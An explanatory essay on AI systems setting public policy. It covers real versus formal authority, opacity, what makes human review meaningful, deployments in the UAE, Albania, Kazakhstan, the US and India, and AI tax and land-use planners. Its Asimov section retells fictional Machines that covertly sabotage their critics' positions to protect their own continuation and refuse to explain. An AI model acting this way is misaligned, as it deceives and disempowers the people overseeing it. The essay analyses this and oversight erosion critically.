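# Government by AI policy directive, and whether people can check directives they do not understand

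## What would it mean for an AI to govern by policy directives?

Government by AI policy directive is a proposed form of rule in which an AI system works out a society's detailed policy, such as its tax rates and subsidies, the size of its grain reserves, and what its farmers plant. It is a form of what political theorists call algocracy, rule in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's part in them. An economy is too complex for any cabinet to follow in full, and a system that could follow more of it might feed and employ people better. But if the system is useful because it handles what people cannot, the officials who sign its directives and the people who live under them may be unable to tell a good directive from a disastrous one.

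Suppose a country runs an AI system for farm policy. Ahead of the next planting season, the system issues a directive to move 12% of the northern wheat land to sorghum (a grain that tolerates drought), cut the subsidy on nitrogen fertiliser by 8%, and raise the national grain reserve from 60 to 95 days of consumption. The directive comes with 4,000 pages of reasons and a promise of 3% more food per hectare.

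### Directives, goals, forecasts and laws

A directive is a specific instruction on policy, with quantities and dates. "Nobody should go hungry after a failed harvest" is a goal. Many policies would serve it, and people who share it may not agree on any of them. "Northern springs will get drier" is a forecast, which can turn out true or false but is not an instruction. The sorghum directive depends on a forecast to justify choosing sorghum over wheat, and on a goal to explain why the choice matters. So a citizen could believe every number in the 4,000 pages and still object, because they think 95 days of grain costs too much or that northern growers should not carry the risk for everyone else.

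The contrast with law comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a critic of central planning. Hayek (1962) wrote in *Planning and the Rule of Law* that under the rule of law, rules "fixed and announced beforehand" bind the government, so that people can foresee how it will use its powers and plan their own affairs. *The Road to Serfdom*, the book that contains this chapter, gives examples of questions that such formal rules cannot settle, such as how many pigs to raise, how many buses to run, and what shoes should cost. To answer them, someone has to weigh the needs of different people and choose between them. The sorghum directive contains a choice of this kind, even though it reads like agronomy.

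In practice, the line between general rules and specific directives is often unclear. The sociologist Max Weber noted in *Bureaucracy* that, under administrative theory, an agency with the power to issue decrees should regulate a matter through general rules, not individual commands for each case. Yet every national budget contains many specific amounts, and a ministry that fixes the grain reserve at 60 days has issued a directive whether or not a computer was involved. An AI changes where the numbers come from and whether anyone else could have worked them out.

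### How an adviser comes to govern

In an advisory role, the AI makes recommendations that take effect only if people adopt them, while in a binding role its output takes effect unless someone stops it. Suppose the AI's output is to replace wheat with sorghum, but the agriculture minister is ill for the month before planting and no deputy steps in. Farmers would plant sorghum if the system were binding and stay with wheat if it were advisory. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes existing schemes that make finer distinctions, separating AI that suggests from AI that offloads a human judgement and AI that supersedes it.

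An advisory role sounds safe, since a person still signs. But the right to decide and control over what happens can come apart, and economists have a model of how. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that all look alike at the start. With probability *E* the superior learns what each project is worth, and raising *E* costs her effort, *g*(*E*). The subordinate learns the same with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, worth α*B* to her on average, where α runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because a blind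 choice of her own could be much worse. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

and the subordinate, who has no formal power at all, settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

If a very good AI adviser takes the subordinate's place, the superior gains little from being informed. Her gain, before counting the effort, is (1 − α*e*)*B*. With a mediocre adviser, say *e* = 0.5 and α = 0.5, that is three quarters of *B*. With *e* = 0.99 and α = 0.95, it is about 6% of *B*. A minister acting sensibly would stop studying farm policy, *E* would fall towards zero, and the adviser would decide nearly everything. This can happen without anyone being lazy or corrupt. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency tend to have the same effect, and a minister with forty files and a planting date faces both.

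The model assumes that the superior knows α. A minister with a new AI system does not, and estimating it should be a large part of any review of the system's directives. Someone who stopped learning because the adviser's interests seemed to match the public's may struggle to notice when they no longer do.

Better constitutional machinery does not obviously help either. Weber wrote that the political master is "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert", even where the master is the whole people, armed with referendums and the right to remove officials. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* adds a mechanism that the economists' model lacks. An algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, and the clerk who could once have overridden it seldom does, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because the clerk has forgotten how. The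 essay does not measure any of this, but the loss of skill matters because a superior in the model can always choose to become informed again, while a ministry that has been signing directives for ten years may have nobody left who could.

An adviser governs when its advice would be taken even if it were bad, so an adviser whose advice is always taken is not necessarily the ruler. Weber warned against inferring power from indispensability, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies but did not rule them. A minister who knows farming, studies each directive and agrees fifty times in a row has kept control. A record of fifty approvals cannot show whether the minister or the adviser governs, because it would look the same either way.

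### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) is set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct the economy of 3.3 billion people. Famine and unemployment are gone. Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids the Machines to harm human beings or let them come to harm. Their role is officially advisory, since they cannot enforce anything. "We feed it data. We take its results. We do what it says," explains one regional governor, who adds that the Machine is only a labour-saving device and that people could manage without it.

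Then small things go wrong. World Steel makes twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico runs two months late, and a food plant in China lays men off. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the director of research to have the Machines checked. He learns that no human could do it, because a team of mathematicians designed a brain, used that brain to design a more complicated one, and repeated this through ten steps. Byerley then gives a Machine the steel data, its own answer and the surplus that followed, and asks it to explain. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

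Byerley then tours the regions, and each governor dismisses the trouble. In the East, waste has risen perhaps a hundredfold, from about 0.001% of turnover to under 0.1%. The governor there attributes this to growth and complexity, a reasonable explanation. Byerley then suspects sabotage. Several of the men involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group hostile to the Machines, and he thinks they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

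Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, argues instead that disobedience cannot work. Each act of it becomes data for the next problem, and the Machine skews its next answer just enough that the disobedient executive does the best thing anyway. She believes the errors are deliberate, because the Machines have concluded that their own destruction would harm humanity more than anything else and are easing their opponents out of positions of influence as gently as they can. They will not explain this, because knowing it would make people unhappy. When Byerley proposes to outlaw the Society, Calvin predicts that he will be hampered at every turn.

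In Sorota's retelling, Byerley learns the truth at this point, but Asimov's ending is less certain. Calvin calls her account a guess and says that people can only keep guessing. That uncertainty matters more than the twist. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how real systems would behave, and it stipulates that the First Law guarantees the Machines' good intentions. Without that guarantee, what Byerley could observe (more waste, a refusal to explain, and critics losing their jobs) would fit a malfunction, or a system working for somebody else, about as well as a benevolent plan.

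### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Several things at once keep Byerley from seeing the reasons for the directives, and they call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell's paper on machine learning, *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity, meaning people's inability to see the reasons for an output.

Deliberate secrecy is one reason people may not understand a directive. The company that built the farm system might guard its methods, or the ministry might withhold the reserve calculation so that grain traders cannot profit from it. Governments have long kept such secrets. Weber called the official secret the specific invention of bureaucracy, and thought that officials defend it well beyond fields such as diplomacy, where it has a practical purpose. A law or a court order can end this secrecy.

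People can also fail to understand a directive because they lack the technical skill. The ministry publishes everything, but the minister cannot read code or a crop model, just as Asimov's governor, who is not an engineer, cannot explain what went wrong with the canal. Training helps, and so does hiring someone who has the skill.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the way machine learning works at scale. A machine learning system adjusts an enormous number of internal quantities together until its outputs fit its data, and none of those quantities need to correspond to anything an agronomist would recognise. An expert with full access could watch the whole calculation run and still not know why it arrived at 12% rather than 9%. Hand-written systems can have a similar problem. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what a human mind can hold,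 even when each rule is readable.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and distinguishes three grades of it. Opacity is "shallow" when the people affected do not know what the system does but the institution running it could find out, "standard" when the analysts do not know either, and "deep" when the analysts could not know however hard they tried. Müller also cites a definition by Durán and Formanek that fits the 4,000 pages well, under which a process is opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps of its justification and cannot survey them all.

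Reasoning can also be incomprehensible, meaning that no person could follow it even if all of it were disclosed. This is close to Müller's deep opacity, but either can occur without the other. Suppose nobody can ever discover why a neural network chose sorghum, but two pages of rainfall records make a sound case for planting it. The system is deeply opaque, but the case for the directive is comprehensible. Now suppose every step of a system is open to inspection, but its argument for the 95 days involves so many interacting markets that no person or team could put it together, even with nothing hidden from them.

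How often this second situation would arise depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the AI's ability in a policy field exceeds that of the people who oversee it. Ordinary bureaucracy offers only partial guidance, because officials can understand each other's reasoning even though the public often cannot. Weber observed that a system of "rationally debatable 'reasons'" stands behind every bureaucratic act, so a minister who cannot assess one agronomist's advice can hire another to argue with him. If the capability gap is wide enough, no human expert could challenge the AI's directives in this way.

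### What a meaningful check requires

A meaningful check is a review that would probably catch a bad directive before it causes serious harm and has the power to stop it.

To catch bad directives, a panel must be able to tell them from good ones. A panel that rejects one directive in ten, roughly at random, would look independent because of its refusals, but it would stop only about a tenth of the bad directives, along with a tenth of the good. A panel that rejected everything would catch every bad directive, but the country would no longer be using the system. A panel's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it checks directives, which depends on how much more likely it is to refuse a bad directive than a good one.

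The deadline for checking the sorghum directive differs from one part to another. Once farmers have planted the sorghum, they cannot switch back to wheat that year. The ministry can restore the fertiliser subsidy within weeks, though some farmers will already have bought less. It can also sell the extra grain in the reserve, perhaps at a loss. A six-month review might therefore be a meaningful check on the reserve but come too late to affect the planting.

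To have the power to stop the directive, a ministry needs a tolerable alternative as well as the legal right to refuse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior has the right to reject a proposal but accepts it because choosing blindly would be worse. A ministry that has kept last year's planting plan usable can refuse the directive to plant sorghum without much loss, but one that has let its own planning lapse will hardly ever dare to use its veto.

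The definition does not require anyone to understand the directive. Reviewers who cannot follow the argument for the 12% might still catch a bad directive by trying it in two districts first or by having a rival system attack it. Understanding is also not enough, since a farmer who understands all 4,000 pages but has no way to object has not checked the directive. As Sorota puts it, "A decision explained is still a decision imposed." People may also be entitled to reasons for purposes other than catching mistakes. Rystrøm and colleagues include among the values of public administration that people affected by a consequential decision should receive reasons they can use to contest it. A directive could pass a meaningful check without those people receiving such reasons.

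## How much governing do AI systems do now?

Governments already use AI systems for work that ranges from drafting rules to serving, at least in name, as a minister. How close a system comes to issuing directives depends on what happens to its output. Officials can rewrite its draft, ignore its advice or outvote it, but its decision takes effect unless someone steps in. A system's official title is a poor guide to how much it governs. Albania's AI minister has the highest title of these systems, but it may govern less than a drafting tool at an American transport agency.

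### Drafting rules

In January 2026 Jesse Coburn of the news organisation ProPublica reported, in *Government by AI?*, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that Gemini should take about 20 minutes to draft a rule. The department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, although rules often take many months. Zerzan said he wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good. Staff had already used Gemini on an aviation rule that the department had not yet published.

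Agency staff can rewrite a rule drafted by AI, the White House can send it back, the public can usually comment, and a court can strike down the final version. These checks work best, though, when somebody at the agency has thought the rule through, which staff used to do by writing it. An engineer who spends months writing a pipeline rule learns why it exempts certain old valves. Someone who proofreads a finished text may catch a wrong exemption but will probably not notice a missing one.

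Another American tool helps to choose which rules to keep. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, had built a system to find regulations that no statute requires. A presentation about the tool gave a target of dropping about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations, and an employee there told the newspaper that it had misread some of them.

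The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a more ambitious plan for its laws. In April 2025 its Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose planned AI system would link federal and local legislation with court rulings, government procedures and public services. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest changes, so ministers could receive proposals that no official had raised. The government also promised to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, but it had not yet built the system.

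A white paper followed in January 2026, written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes the paper's centrepiece as a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's regulatory system that proposes amendments and simulates their effects on the economy and society. Humans would make the decision at every critical point. But the same system would write the amendment and predict its consequences, so a legislator who approves the amendment because the simulation looks good has no independent check on it. The Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said in January that the system was still in development and insisted that authority "must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

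### The UAE's AI advisers

The UAE has gone further than any other government discussed here in giving AI a formal role in its cabinet. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The system would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*.

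Ministers are free to ignore the system's advice. The announcement did not name the model or its supplier, or give any test results. The government also did not explain who would choose the questions put to the system, or whether anyone outside the meeting would see its answers. A system that answers only what ministers ask has much less influence than one that comments on every item before they speak.

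In April 2026 the government adopted stronger language, announcing that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI means systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Taken literally, this means AI systems would run a large part of the federal government.

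It is unclear what the 50% is a share of. If the government counts services, renewing a licence and setting an import tariff might each count as one, and a ministry could reach 50% without using AI for any contested political choice. The early steps fit this modest reading. According to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, in May 2026 the Cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, along with a plan to train 80,000 employees. The government also launched its first four AI agents that month, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* mostly describes these agents as helping staff. For example, the procurement agent "supports procurement teams", and the customer service agent finds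 information for the people who answer the public.

These agents apply policy to individual cases rather than setting it, as a directive does. An agent that checks whether a company has paid the right tax applies a rate that somebody else chose. But many decisions on cases can add up to a policy. If an audit agent sent inspectors mainly to restaurants and hardly ever to property developers, restaurants would face a stricter tax regime than the one in the law, even though no minister chose it. Anyone checking such an agent would need to look at the pattern across thousands of files, since each audit could look reasonable by itself.

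By August 2026 the project had a strategic track that included policymaking. More than 100 federal officials launched it at a workshop under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to the Indian news agency ANI in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In September the newspaper Aletihad (2026) reported that the projects ministries had submitted would launch "in the coming phase", so much of the April programme was still to come.

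The way the government will assess officials is more troubling than the slogans. During the two-year programme, it will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the new systems. A minister who keeps a manual process as a fallback, or delays an agent for six months to test it, may therefore get a worse review. Yet a fallback and time to test are much of what a ministry needs to refuse a bad directive.

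### Who issues a Cabinet decision?

On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse the policies, programmes and legislation brought before ministers. They assess each item's financial, economic, social and environmental impact, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and recommend what to do. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", and the system will also follow up on how ministries carry out decisions.

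We can't tell much about how far the advisers disagree from the fact that there are thirty-two of them. If they all run on the same underlying model and read the same approved sources, they could make the same mistake, so a minister would learn less from agreement between the economic and environmental advisers than from agreement between two independent experts. The government has not explained how the advisers are built, how often they conflict, or what happens when they do. Whoever approves the sources also has considerable influence over the recommendations.

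At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved "a system to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework". Agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor would support it, and the stated aims were continuity of work and speed. The system might only do administrative work. Cabinets often need to settle routine matters between meetings, and software could circulate a paper, collect the ministers' approvals and publish the result. But the system could also make AI recommendations binding. If the framework let a recommendation become a Cabinet decision whenever no minister objected within two days, a busy Cabinet would be governing by AI directive on every paper it had no time to read.

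The government's announcement left out the few procedural details that make the difference: whether silence counts as consent, which subjects qualify, and whether a minister can pull an item back for discussion. The word "support" favours the dull reading, as does a federal decree-law that the government issued in December 2026. Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) reports that the law allows AI systems to analyse and recommend but prohibits them from replacing a competent authority in the exercise of its discretion. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) adds that using a system does not transfer or delegate an authority's powers to it.

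On paper, that rules out a binding AI directive on anything that calls for judgement. The decree-law is weaker against an adviser whose advice ministers always take, because it exempts tools that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, provided they cannot choose a course of action or carry one out through other systems. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the decree-law protects formal authority, but real authority can pass to an exempt tool that only makes suggestions. The Cabinet AI Advisor may or may not be exempt, because it mainly makes recommendations but officials call it agentic.

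Where the law does apply, people must review the system's outputs, but only in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system works. The body using the system assesses that risk, so a minister whose performance review depends on fast adoption may head the body that decides how much checking a new system needs. Officials must also tell a person when AI played a substantial part in a decision with legal effects on that person specifically. This would presumably cover a farmer who was refused a licence, but might not cover one whose fertiliser subsidy fell along with everyone else's.

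### A vote in Kazakhstan and a ministry in Albania

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The fund holds the state's stakes in companies that produce oil and uranium and run the railways, so the board's decisions affect the whole economy. The fund had trained SKAI on Kazakh law and on its own records, including board decisions since 2008. This training should help SKAI detect when a proposal departs from precedent, but it may not help SKAI detect when the precedent was a mistake.

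A single vote on a board usually doesn't change the result. Suppose SKAI sat with eight human directors and the majority decided. Its vote would change the result only if the humans split four to four. If each human voted independently with a 50% chance of voting yes, that would happen 27% of the time. If the chance were 90%, which may be more realistic for a board that approves most of what management proposes, it would happen about 0.5% of the time. SKAI's analysis could matter far more than its vote, because one paper could persuade three directors before the meeting. To know how much SKAI governs, an outsider would need to see those papers and know what directors thought before they read them.

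Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further, at least in title. In September 2025 he presented Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of an Albanian actress, as a member of his government responsible for public procurement. He promised that decisions on public tenders would gradually move from ministries to Diella, and that this would make them "100% free of corruption". That would put Diella at the deciding end of the scale, because awarding a contract commits public money. It would still be some way from setting economic policy, because Diella would only choose contractors for projects, such as roads, that officials had already decided to build.

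The opposition objected that a machine could not be a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, and only citizens with the right to vote are eligible, so software does not qualify. The president's decree offered a way around this by making Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation. That gives the public a person to hold accountable, but it also weakens the claim that Diella is a minister. If Rama holds the powers, Diella is a tool of the prime minister's office, and he can overrule it or switch it off.

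Diella's work was clerical. It started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, and by September it had helped issue about 36,600 documents, according to the government. By the end of 2025, Diella was not known to have awarded any tenders. The government had not published the criteria Diella would use to compare bids or a procedure for losing bidders to challenge its choices.

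In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. These are accusations, not convictions, and they concern the agency's own contracts rather than anything Diella did. They still show a weakness in the original promise, because the people who run an AI system can take bribes even though the system cannot. A corrupt official could write the tender so that only one company qualified, or change the weight given to price, and the system would then pick the intended winner. The power to steer contracts would have moved from the ministries to the agency that maintains the software.

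### Forecasts for farmers

AI has reached far more people through farming forecasts than through work in any cabinet. Before the 2025 monsoon, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts of when the rains would begin. The forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European weather centre with more than a century of Indian rainfall records, and they gave farmers up to four weeks' notice. This helps because farmers who sow after an early shower can lose their seed if the rain then stops. The 2025 monsoon did stall after an early start, and the forecasts had predicted the pause.

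In the ministry's telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they changed their plans because of the forecast, for instance by sowing at a different time or choosing another crop. These are farmers' own accounts, so they cannot show how much the messages changed. An experiment in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana provides better evidence that farmers respond to such forecasts. Burlig, Jina, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, gave a randomly chosen group of villages a forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier spent more on their crops.

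The forecasts influence what people plant, as the imaginary sorghum directive would. But roughly half or more of the surveyed farmers changed nothing, and they faced no penalty. The message gives a likely date for the rain, and each farmer considers it alongside things the forecaster does not know, such as a debt due in October or a field that floods. Two neighbours can believe the same forecast and sensibly make opposite choices, whereas the sorghum directive would take that choice away from some farmers.

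A government could turn the forecast into something close to a directive without changing its wording. If state banks lent only to farmers who sowed on the forecast date, or crop insurance paid only those farmers, many could no longer afford to ignore it. The same applies if officials deliver subsidised seed only for the crop the system recommends. How binding a piece of advice is therefore depends on what people lose by refusing it.

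### The distance to binding directives

No state is known to have given an AI system a binding role in setting tax rates, subsidies or planting quotas. SKAI can be outvoted, Diella had not received its promised powers over tenders by the end of 2025, and American officials still sign the rules that Gemini drafts. The UAE comes closest, because its systems already have a formal place in general economic policymaking. But it has announced only an advisory role for them, and its new law reserves discretion for human authorities.

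States already have the technical ability to go further. A minister could ask a current model for a full table of fertiliser subsidies, with dates, and get one, though it might not be any good. The remaining step to a binding directive is legal and administrative, and it could be short. In the UAE, the Cabinet writes the detailed rules under the decree-law and can make special ones for particular sectors, and a rule that treats silence as approval would need only a paragraph.

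It is much harder to measure how far governments have gone by the other route, where officials keep the final say but stop using it. None of these governments publishes its AI's recommendations alongside officials' final decisions. A run of approvals proves little by itself, so a useful record would also include what the ministry's staff proposed before they saw the AI's answer. If the staff had proposed a 60-day grain reserve, the AI recommended 95 days and the minister approved 95, the public would at least know that the AI had changed the policy, and could ask the minister why.

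## How does an AI work out a tax schedule or a planting plan?

Researchers who want a good policy have a computer search for one, because a single table of subsidies from a chatbot comes with no evidence that it is better than the alternatives. The program tries a policy in a simulated economy, scores the result, changes the policy and tries again, sometimes millions of times. The quality of the final policy depends on how realistically the simulated people behave and on what the score measures.

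### Searching when people respond

Suppose a worker earns 10 coins an hour and finds each extra hour harder than the last, so that she would need *h*²/2 coins to make up for the effort of working *h* hours. With no tax, she does best by working 10 hours and earning 100 coins. At a tax rate of 50%, she works 5 hours, earns 50 coins and pays 25 in tax. At 90%, she works one hour, earns 10 coins and pays 9. A planner that assumed she would still earn 100 coins would expect the 90% rate to raise 90 coins instead of 9.

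The search therefore runs on two levels. A planner picks tax rates, the simulated people change how much they work to suit themselves, and the planner adjusts the rates in whatever direction raises the score. In symbols, the planner looks for

best τ = arg max over τ of E[*W*(*l*₁, …, *l*ₙ; τ)]

where each *l*ᵢ = arg max over *l* of E[*u*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *T*(*z*ᵢ) + *R*, *l*)]

"Arg max" means the value that makes the expression after it as large as possible, and E means the average over chance events. τ is the list of tax rates, one for each income bracket. Each of the *n* people chooses an amount of work *l*ᵢ and earns an income *z*ᵢ before tax. *T*(*z*ᵢ) is the tax due on that income under τ, and *R* is the equal share of the revenue that the government pays back to each person. A person's utility *u*ᵢ, or well-being, rises with money and falls with work. *W* is the welfare score, which combines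 everybody's situation into a single number.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) solved a problem of this form with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. In its simulation, four or ten workers on a small grid gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each house pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets seven tax rates, each between 0 and 100% in steps of five percentage points. Its inputs include prices and what everyone owns, but not how skilled anyone is.

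Training both levels at once is unstable, because each change in the tax rates alters which behaviour pays. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered it:

1. The workers learned in a world without taxes. Effort cost them little at first, since otherwise they tended to learn that doing nothing was best.
2. Taxes arrived at close to random rates, with a cap that started at 10% and gradually rose. This taught the workers to respond sensibly to many different schedules.
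3. The planner's choices became less random and moved towards rates that raised the score, while the workers went on adapting. This phase and the one before it took a billion steps together.

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on an extra coin of income, at income *z*, as

τ(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*)*e*(*z*))

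*G*(*z*) is the weight that society gives to people earning more than *z*, *a*(*z*) describes how quickly the number of earners falls above that income, and *e*(*z*) is the elasticity, or how strongly incomes respond to the tax rate. A higher elasticity means a lower tax rate.

Zheng and colleagues first checked their method in a simple economy that met the assumptions of Saez's formula, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates as the formula. In the grid world with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity, and by 8% on a score that adds up utilities and gives poorer workers more weight. With ten workers, it led by 8.6% and 2%.

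The formula did worse than the planner because it treats each person's response as independent of everyone else's. When the tax on high incomes rose in the grid world, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less even though their own tax rate had not changed. A standard regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If *G* were 0.2 and *a* were 2, using 3 instead of 0.87 would cut the tax rate from 31% to 12%. Zheng and colleagues used the best value in the formula, so poor tuning does not explain why the planner did better.

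The winning schedule looked odd because, on average, it taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side most lightly. Zheng and colleagues could trace some of the effects, but wrote that the complexity of these worlds made it impossible to give "an intuitive explanation" of the schedules. The seven tax rates are easy to read, but even with at most ten workers in the economy, the people who built it could not say in simple terms why those rates were the best ones.

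Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier version in a paper also called *The AI Economist*, and reported a 16% improvement over Saez among simulated workers. But when people recruited online played the game for money, the AI's schedule only roughly matched Saez on equality and productivity, although it did better on the score that favours people with low incomes.

### Planners built from language models

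More recent systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to simulate both the planner and the people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker had a skill level drawn from US census data and a written persona, such as a 32-year-old founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers chose their weekly hours. The planner used the same model and was given summaries of incomes and well-being, along with the best tax schedules so far. It could then change each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points a year.

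The planner's schedule scored 93% higher than US federal tax rates. A schedule that the researchers tuned, loosely following Saez, scored 114% higher, but they found it by adjusting the planner's solution. The language model therefore came fairly close to the best schedule anyone found, just by reading and writing text.

The 93% gain is in a score that deducts a penalty whenever a worker is dissatisfied with the taxes, so it does not mean that the workers were nearly twice as rich. Karten and colleagues made the penalty large enough that getting one bracket wrong halves a worker's utility. Much of the gain may therefore come from setting taxes that match the personas' opinions about tax. The result also depended heavily on the planner's instructions. When the researchers removed the instruction to stick with schedules that had worked, the planner's score fell from 85% to 63% of the best value.

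In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months. Every month a language model decided how willing each household was to work and how much of its money to spend. Another model, TaxAgent, set the tax rates. Wang and colleagues compared it with the Saez formula, US federal rates and a free market without taxes, again scoring each system by equality times productivity. TaxAgent scored about the same as the Saez formula and the US rates for the first 40 months, then scored higher for most of the remaining months.

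This comparison measured productivity by households' wealth, and the published formula does not adjust wealth for inflation. Inflation under TaxAgent was about 8%, enough to roughly double prices over ten years, while the Saez schedule had the lowest inflation. Some of TaxAgent's lead over Saez may therefore be due to inflation. Inflation cannot explain the whole ranking, though, because the free market had the most inflation and the worst score.

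Researchers have since made the simulations more realistic. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued that the AI Economist's world of wood and stone was too far from a real economy for its policies to transfer well. Their platform, *EconGym*, has up to 10,000 simulated people and more than 25 policy problems, including pensions and interest rates. In complex settings, AI systems guided by classical economic methods did best.

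In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households to imitate recorded household behaviour and tuned the rest of the simulator to national statistics. The simulator's forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output and consumption. A language model that tried out tax policies in the simulator before choosing one achieved 10.3% higher simulated GDP during an epidemic than a language model that chose directly. This is good evidence that trial runs help a planner do well in a simulator, but much weaker evidence that they would help a real treasury.

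### Planting plans

A land-use planner cannot test huge numbers of plans on real fields, and a detailed simulation of the carbon in soil and plants takes too long to run for each one. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with two models. The predictor is a surrogate, a fast stand-in for the simulation, and estimates how much carbon a change in land use would release or absorb. The prescriptor proposes what to do with a given piece of land.

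The researchers trained the predictor on land-use records from 1851 to 2011, with carbon figures from the slow simulation, and tested it on the following ten years. Nobody knows the best use of each piece of land, so the prescriptor had no correct answers to learn from, and they evolved it instead. They started with 100 small neural networks, used the predictor to score each one's proposals, produced the next 100 by mixing and slightly altering the better ones, and repeated this for 100 generations.

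The search scored each network on carbon and on how little land it changed. It therefore produced a range of plans, from cautious to drastic, in which no plan could improve on one score without getting worse on the other. The researchers also added two networks of their own design to the starting population, one that changed nothing and one that turned as much land as possible into forest. Without these two networks, the search missed the cautious half of the range, which a government would be most likely to use.

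One evolved plan from the middle of the menu changed 19.7% of the land and absorbed 18 tonnes of carbon per hectare. The best simple rule changed about as much land and absorbed 14 tonnes. But when Young and colleagues compared the two on 24,204 pieces of land, the evolved plan was better on both measures in only one. Its average was better because it made a few very large changes where they saved the most carbon and left most places nearly unchanged. Under such a plan, the national average would look excellent even though farmers in a few districts would lose most of their fields.

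This system could not have produced the sorghum directive. It divides the world into squares about 28 km across at the equator and treats all crops as one kind of land, so it cannot distinguish wheat from sorghum.

### The choice inside the score

Someone has to decide how policies are scored before an AI can search for the best one. Suppose policy A gives an equality of 0.5 and an output of 100, while policy B gives an equality of 0.7 and an output of 80. If the score is equality times output, B wins by 56 to 50. If the score is output alone, A wins by 100 to 80. Two AIs using these two scores could therefore recommend different policies even if both searched perfectly.

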